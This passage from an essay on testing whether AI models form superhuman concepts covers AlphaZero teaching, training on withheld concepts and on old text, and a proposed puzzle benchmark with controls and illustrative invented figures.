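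A large enough search through activations will turn up directions that fit some examples by chance, so a false concept can look convincing. In other cases there may be no concept to teach, as with the Go moves that Griffiths discusses. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that a chess program may rate a position as winning only because it can follow a long sequence of exact moves, often more than most players can manage.

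Three checks can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Check | Bad explanation | No real concept | Human limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a weaker model the same lessons | Could go either way | It doesn't improve on new cases | It improves on new cases |
| Have several teachers try separately | Some succeed | All fail | All fail |
| Let pupils study for months | Some work it out | They make no lasting progress | Progress stops well short of the model |

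Testing the lessons on a weaker model is inexpensive, and researchers can restart it as often as necessary. If the model learns from lessons that people couldn't learn from, the lessons contain real information. But an earlier version of AlphaZero has the same structure as the version that teaches it and much the same training, so it may learn things from examples that no person would notice. It may also fail where people succeed, because people can use language and comparisons with other subjects. A model with a different structure and training would be more informative. Researchers should also test the weaker model without search, in case the lessons help only a model that can calculate many moves ahead.

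Several teachers are useful because different explanations may work for different pupils. A concept that makes no sense in one mathematical language may be easy to understand in another. But the teachers have to work separately, or they may all repeat the same mistake.

Learning a concept can take longer than most experiments allow. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's using a family of functions that had gone out of fashion. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, and accepted that it was essentially right only once others had proved the same result. Venkatesh suggests that the proof's old-fashioned style may have contributed, along with Heegner's status as an outsider and imprecisions in the work the proof relied on. Asking mathematicians in 1960 whether they could follow Heegner's ideas would have produced a misleading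 answer, because the ideas were within their abilities and later became the starting point of a modern theory.

All three checks together can't prove that nobody will ever learn a concept, because a better teacher might later succeed. They could make a human limit the most likely explanation for pupils' failure, especially if pupils learned other concepts of similar length from the same teachers.

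### Language models as teachers

AlphaZero couldn't explain itself, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples, but language models can at least try to explain themselves. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people its concepts in conversation, tracking what each person understands and adapting to it. They hope people will learn superhuman concepts this way. They also admit that such teaching is hard to evaluate, because the person's replies shape the lesson, and that it suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive.

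Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested part of this idea. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of a behaviour such as flattery or wrong answers. They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on wrong answers, the model described a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers.

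Hewitt and colleagues checked such a description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. This shows whether the description captures the concept for the model, but not whether a person would understand it. They also found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. If a model offered one as a definition, the definition would pass the check without helping a person understand the concept.

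*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote down the unspoken knowledge of experienced tutors, and novice tutors received randomly assigned versions of it. Each novice then replied to five students who had made mistakes, and the researchers compared how useful and caring the replies were. The experiment tests whether people can apply a lesson to new cases, as a test of machine concepts must, but the knowledge came from human experts.

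No single study seems to have yet found a concept in a language model that people lack, had the model teach it, and compared the pupils with a control group. This would be harder in one respect than the AlphaZero study, in which Schut and colleagues could compare AlphaZero's games with a large record of human play. A language model is trained on so much human writing that it is hard to show that a concept came from anywhere else.

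## How to design a test

One test is to remove a known human concept from the training data and see whether a model still learns it. If it does, the concept can't have come from people's writing.

### Withholding zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried this with the number zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums, such as 4 + 9 − 5 = 8, with two to four single digits on the left. No sum had a zero on the left or an answer of zero. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

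Some psychologists think that children use number words as placeholders for concepts they don't have yet, so Zeng and colleagues also tested whether language helps. They trained one model the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights) on English web text before training it on arithmetic. They first removed documents with mathematical symbols from the web text and changed most numerals to words.

Without zeros in the training sums, no model learned to handle them, whether or not it had been trained on English. Two open models with a billion weights also failed. But when 64 of the training sums contained a zero, the model trained on English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model of the same size that wasn't trained on English needed about twice as many examples to do as well.

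This looks like good evidence for the missing-ability argument, since the models learned the concept quickly but didn't invent it, even though Zeng and colleagues had withheld zero only partly. The digit 0 still appeared in answers such as 10, and the English text still contained number words.

However, answering 3 − 3 required more than the concept. It also required guessing that people write "0", and someone who understood that nothing was left might have left the answer blank. When Zeng and colleagues withheld each of the other digits in turn, those in the middle of the range were the easiest to work out, while 9 was among the hardest, along with 0. Nine isn't a deep concept, so part of the difficulty with 0 probably comes from its position at the end of the range. The models also had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

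People also took a long time to develop the concept of zero. Zeng and colleagues count more than 2,400 years between the Babylonians' first steps towards it and Brahmagupta's definition of zero as a number in 628.

### Withholding physics

Benson-Tilsen has suggested a more demanding version with angular momentum, the quantity that stays the same when a spinning skater pulls in both arms and speeds up. Developers would remove everything about angular momentum, including the mathematics, from a language model's training text, but keep text about momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think before asking it questions about angular momentum. Correct answers would surprise Benson-Tilsen, because angular momentum is new in a way that "red and smaller than a microwave" isn't.

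The experiment would be expensive because it means training a capable model from scratch. Deciding what to remove is also hard. For example, Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times follows from the conservation of angular momentum. Leaving the law in gives away part of the answer, but taking it out removes some of the best evidence a model could use to find the concept.

A simpler rule is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have since trained models on old text, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Michael Hla trained a model only on text from before 1900, then described experiments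 to it, such as those showing the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but mostly it imitated the language of old physics texts without working out how the phenomena are related.

Hla also gave the model a very large hint: Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the hard step in general relativity was forming the assumptions, and that a language model could plausibly do the deductions once it had them. If so, a test has to score the concept separately from what a solver deduces with it.

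### Leaks and small models

Later knowledge easily gets into collections of old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. It still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version learned about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and catalogues can give the wrong date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the catalogue dated some long-running series by their first volume.

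Knowledge can also leak in when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had a modern Claude model rate their model's answers, and a smaller version of their model started answering in lists, as chatbots often do. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by building each training answer from the words of a passage written before 1914, plus a few function words such as "the".

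A model can pass a leak test because it remembers little. Luo and colleagues asked about 1,744 historical events, and one version of their model correctly dated and described only 0.1% of those after its cutoff, but also only 6.2% of those before it, which it was supposed to know. It might therefore contain leaked knowledge that these questions didn't bring out.

These models are also weak. After seeing examples, the one from 1930 can write only one-line Python programs or slight variations on the examples. If it failed to find one of Einstein's theories, we would learn little about GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models need more text, and the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

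A much cheaper option is to use a modern model and try to hide the concept from it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) uses prompts stating that the model's memory ends on a certain date. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. In both cases the knowledge is still in the weights, and a strong model may recognise a famous discovery without its usual vocabulary.

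Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by training a model only on simulated data. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of finding the law of gravity, it produced a different wrong law for each system. A model can therefore learn useful patterns without finding the one rule that covers all the cases, so a test should check for that rule directly.

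### A test without a known answer

Even a perfect test of this kind could show only that a model can invent what people have already invented. To test whether it can go further, researchers need problems for which nobody has a good concept. They also need to decide beforehand how to score a concept, because experts disagree when they judge finished work. For example, the essay on Bruce Schneier's site treats the disproof of the unit distance conjecture as a new use of known techniques, but 张 reports that Mullainathan calls it a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions.

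A puzzle with coloured beads shows what such a test could look for. A solver has a string of red and blue beads and may replace any red bead with two blue ones or remove three blue beads in a row. Both moves also work in reverse. Can red-red-blue become blue-blue?

Instead of trying moves until something works, one can count 1 for each blue bead and 2 for each red one, and take the remainder on division by 3. Neither move changes this remainder, and one can always make every bead blue and then remove them in threes, so two strings can be turned into each other exactly when their remainders match. Both strings here have remainder 2, so the change is possible. The remainder replaces a search with a sum, and it can also be used to answer a different question, because it shows that all possible strings fall into exactly three groups.

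A real test would use rules for which nobody knows such a shortcut. It could work as follows:

1. A program picks random rules for strings of six colours and discards any that standard methods solve quickly. It then generates 200 study problems. To solve one, a solver must give either a list of moves or a proof that no list exists, and another program can check both.
2. The model studies these problems with a fixed amount of computation. It writes down one concept, meaning a definition and the rules for using it, in at most 1,000 words.
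3. The organisers freeze the text. Only then do they generate 300 test problems, including some with much longer strings.
4. They give the text to independent solvers, which are models from other developers that have never seen these rules. The solvers start each problem afresh, so they can't learn from earlier ones.
5. The organisers compare how many problems the solvers get right with the concept and with several alternatives, using the same limit on tokens except where extra computation is the alternative.

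Separating the writer from the solvers follows from Zahavy's distinction between forming assumptions and drawing conclusions from them. Testing on new problems follows from Aenugu's proposed criterion for reuse, that a concept should make a range of problems easier to solve on average.

With random rules, there may be no concept to find. If the designers build one in, as with the beads, people already know it and the test measures only rediscovery. It seems best to use both kinds of rule family. Families with a built-in concept show whether the procedure can detect a useful concept when there is one, and the random families are the actual test.

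### What to compare the concept with

Solvers might do better with the model's text for several dull reasons, and each needs its own control:

| What the solvers get instead | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | The solvers could already do the problems |
| Text of equal length, such as a concept for different rules | Any extra text helps |
| A list of abbreviations | The text only saves space |
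| No text, but more computation | The effort spent on the concept would have helped as much if spent on search |
| A concept from human experts, of the same maximum length | People could have found one as good |

A program can write the abbreviations by giving short names to the sequences that recur most often in the study problems. For example, it might write "R5" for five red beads in a row. Abbreviations leave room for more reasoning within the token limit, so they may help slightly.

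In this control, solvers should get as much extra computation in total as the model used to find its concept. If the model used 30 million tokens on the study problems and there are 300 test problems, solvers would get an extra 100,000 tokens per test problem, raising their usual 50,000 to 150,000.

The experts should work from the same 200 study problems. Their concept needn't have taken the same resources to find, because this comparison is about which concept is better. The organisers should still report the resources used to find each one.

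### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of the 300 test problems that solvers might get right under three outcomes.

| What the solvers get | Better concept | More search | Harder restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unrelated text | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Abbreviations | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three times the computation | 41% | 61% | 41% |
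| The experts' concept | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| The model's concept | 78% | 50% | 18% |

With 300 problems per condition, chance alone can produce a gap of about eight percentage points between two success rates near 50%. The 26-point gap between the two concepts under "Better concept" is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the two-point gap under "More search".

"Better concept" is the pattern that would support superhuman abstraction. In this pattern, the model's text helps much more than extra search does, and more than the best concept the experts could write in the same space. That would be evidence against the claim that models outperform people only by searching more, but it would not show whether people could learn the concept.

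Under "More search", the model's concept raises the success rate from 30% to 50%. The experts' concept raises it just as much, and solvers do better still if they spend the extra computation on searching, as the recombination view predicts. Without these controls, the model's concept would look more impressive than it is. The evidence for the recombination view would be stronger if the model that wrote the concept could solve most of the problems without it, because the model's advantage would then clearly come from something else.

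Under "Harder restatement", the solvers do worse with the concept than with nothing. Unrelated text of the same length hardly affects them, so length isn't the reason. The organisers should then repeat the test with 150,000 tokens per problem. If the success rate with the concept rises to 70%, against 41% without it, the concept is good but slow to apply. If it stays below 41%, the model's restatement makes the problems harder, at least for these solvers.

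An average can also hide a failure to generalise. Suppose the 78% is an average of 95% on 200 strings of familiar length and 44% on 100 much longer ones, while the experts' concept scores 52% on both. The model's text would then be more like a good list of cases, and the experts would have the better abstraction.

One set of rules isn't enough either, because the experts might have missed something. The organisers could repeat the procedure with 20 sets. If neither side were better, the model's concept would win at least 15 of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

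### Who represents human ability

Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, ask what it means for an AI system to do mathematics at or beyond a human level, and stress that mathematics is a group activity. The choice of people to compare a model with can easily decide the result of a test like this one.

A single expert is the cheapest baseline but the least informative, because the model could win through breadth alone, by using a standard idea from a field the expert never studied. A team with a dozen specialities largely removes that advantage. If the model still wins, its concept probably isn't one that another specialist could have supplied.

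A whole field working for ten years comes closest to what people usually mean by human capacity, though even ten years may be too short, given how long people took to define zero and groups. Running such a comparison on new problems would take ten years, and by then the field will have been using AI. Models trained on old text offer a rough substitute. For example, one could compare the concepts of a model whose knowledge ends in 1930 with those that physicists had published by 1940, provided the model is capable enough and no later text has leaked into its training data.

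A reasonable compromise is a team of specialists who work for a month with ordinary computers but no language models. A win for the model would support only the claim that its concept is better than what such a team can find in a month. The organisers could publish the problems afterwards, keep the model's concept secret, and invite anyone to beat it. The claim would get stronger each year that nobody did. Secrecy matters because people can improve on an idea more easily after seeing it, as Lamzouri's shorter proof suggests.

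Both sides also need the same number of tries. If six experts each write a concept and the organisers use the best, the model should get six tries too. The organisers can use a few held-back study problems to choose the best concept on each side.

### The language for counting length

The limit of 1,000 words favours people, because an expert can simply write "group", while a model has to spell out a new concept.

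To compare compactness, the organisers therefore need to fix a formal language in advance, as with any description length. For the bead puzzles, it might contain only beads, moves, whole numbers and basic logic. The remainder rule would then have to define remainders, which would make it slightly longer. In a language that already has remainders, the same rule would take about a dozen symbols.

Since the choice of language matters most for short concepts like these, the organisers should measure the length of each concept in two languages, perhaps the minimal one and Lean with Mathlib. If the model's concept is shorter in both, that is fairly good evidence that it is more compact. If the two results conflict, the organisers shouldn't claim that either side's concept is more compact, though the success rates would still be valid.

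### Keeping the answers out

Even under a length limit, a text can contain the answers to the test. Yes-or-no answers to 300 problems take 300 bits, or about 40 characters. Test designers can prevent this by generating the problems after the text is frozen. They can also ask for a list of moves or a proof, so that a bare yes or no isn't enough.

The model could still learn patterns that are specific to the program that generates the problems. For instance, the program might create solvable problems by starting with one string and making ten random moves. Solvers would then benefit a lot from a text with the advice to look for routes of ten moves, even if it contained nothing about the rules of the puzzle. A second program, written by people who haven't seen the first, should therefore generate some of the test problems.

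A text might also contain a method that works for only one kind of question. The organisers can check for this by adding another kind of question, such as how many groups the strings fall into. A concept like the remainder would help with that much more than a recipe for finding moves.

Finally, models may respond to wording that means nothing to people, as with the machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found. Using solvers from other developers makes this less likely to affect the result. The organisers can also have another model reword the text or translate it into Lean, then test it again. If the benefit disappears, it may have come from the wording, though the rewriting could also have lost something important.

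### If no person can judge the concept

A program can check the solvers' answers, so the organisers can find out whether a concept works without anyone understanding it. They could establish that a text helps, that it helps more than the experts' concept, and that it still helps on longer strings, even if everyone who reads it finds it meaningless.

They would have much more trouble saying whether it is one idea, thirty unrelated tricks that happen to work together, or something else. Removing parts of the text and testing again would give a clue, since tricks should fail one at a time, while a single idea should stop working altogether. But a single idea can also have parts that matter only occasionally. The text might even describe a known human concept in an unfamiliar form, and people who didn't understand the text could easily miss that.

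The test also covers only concepts that a model can write down. A model might have an alien abstraction that exists only as a pattern in its weights, with no description short enough for another model to use. A model with such an abstraction would fail the test, so a failure is weak evidence against the strong view.

People also choose the problems. They can test a concept they don't understand by applying it to a question they do understand, such as whether one string of beads can become another. If a concept helped only with questions people can't formulate, they couldn't test it this way.
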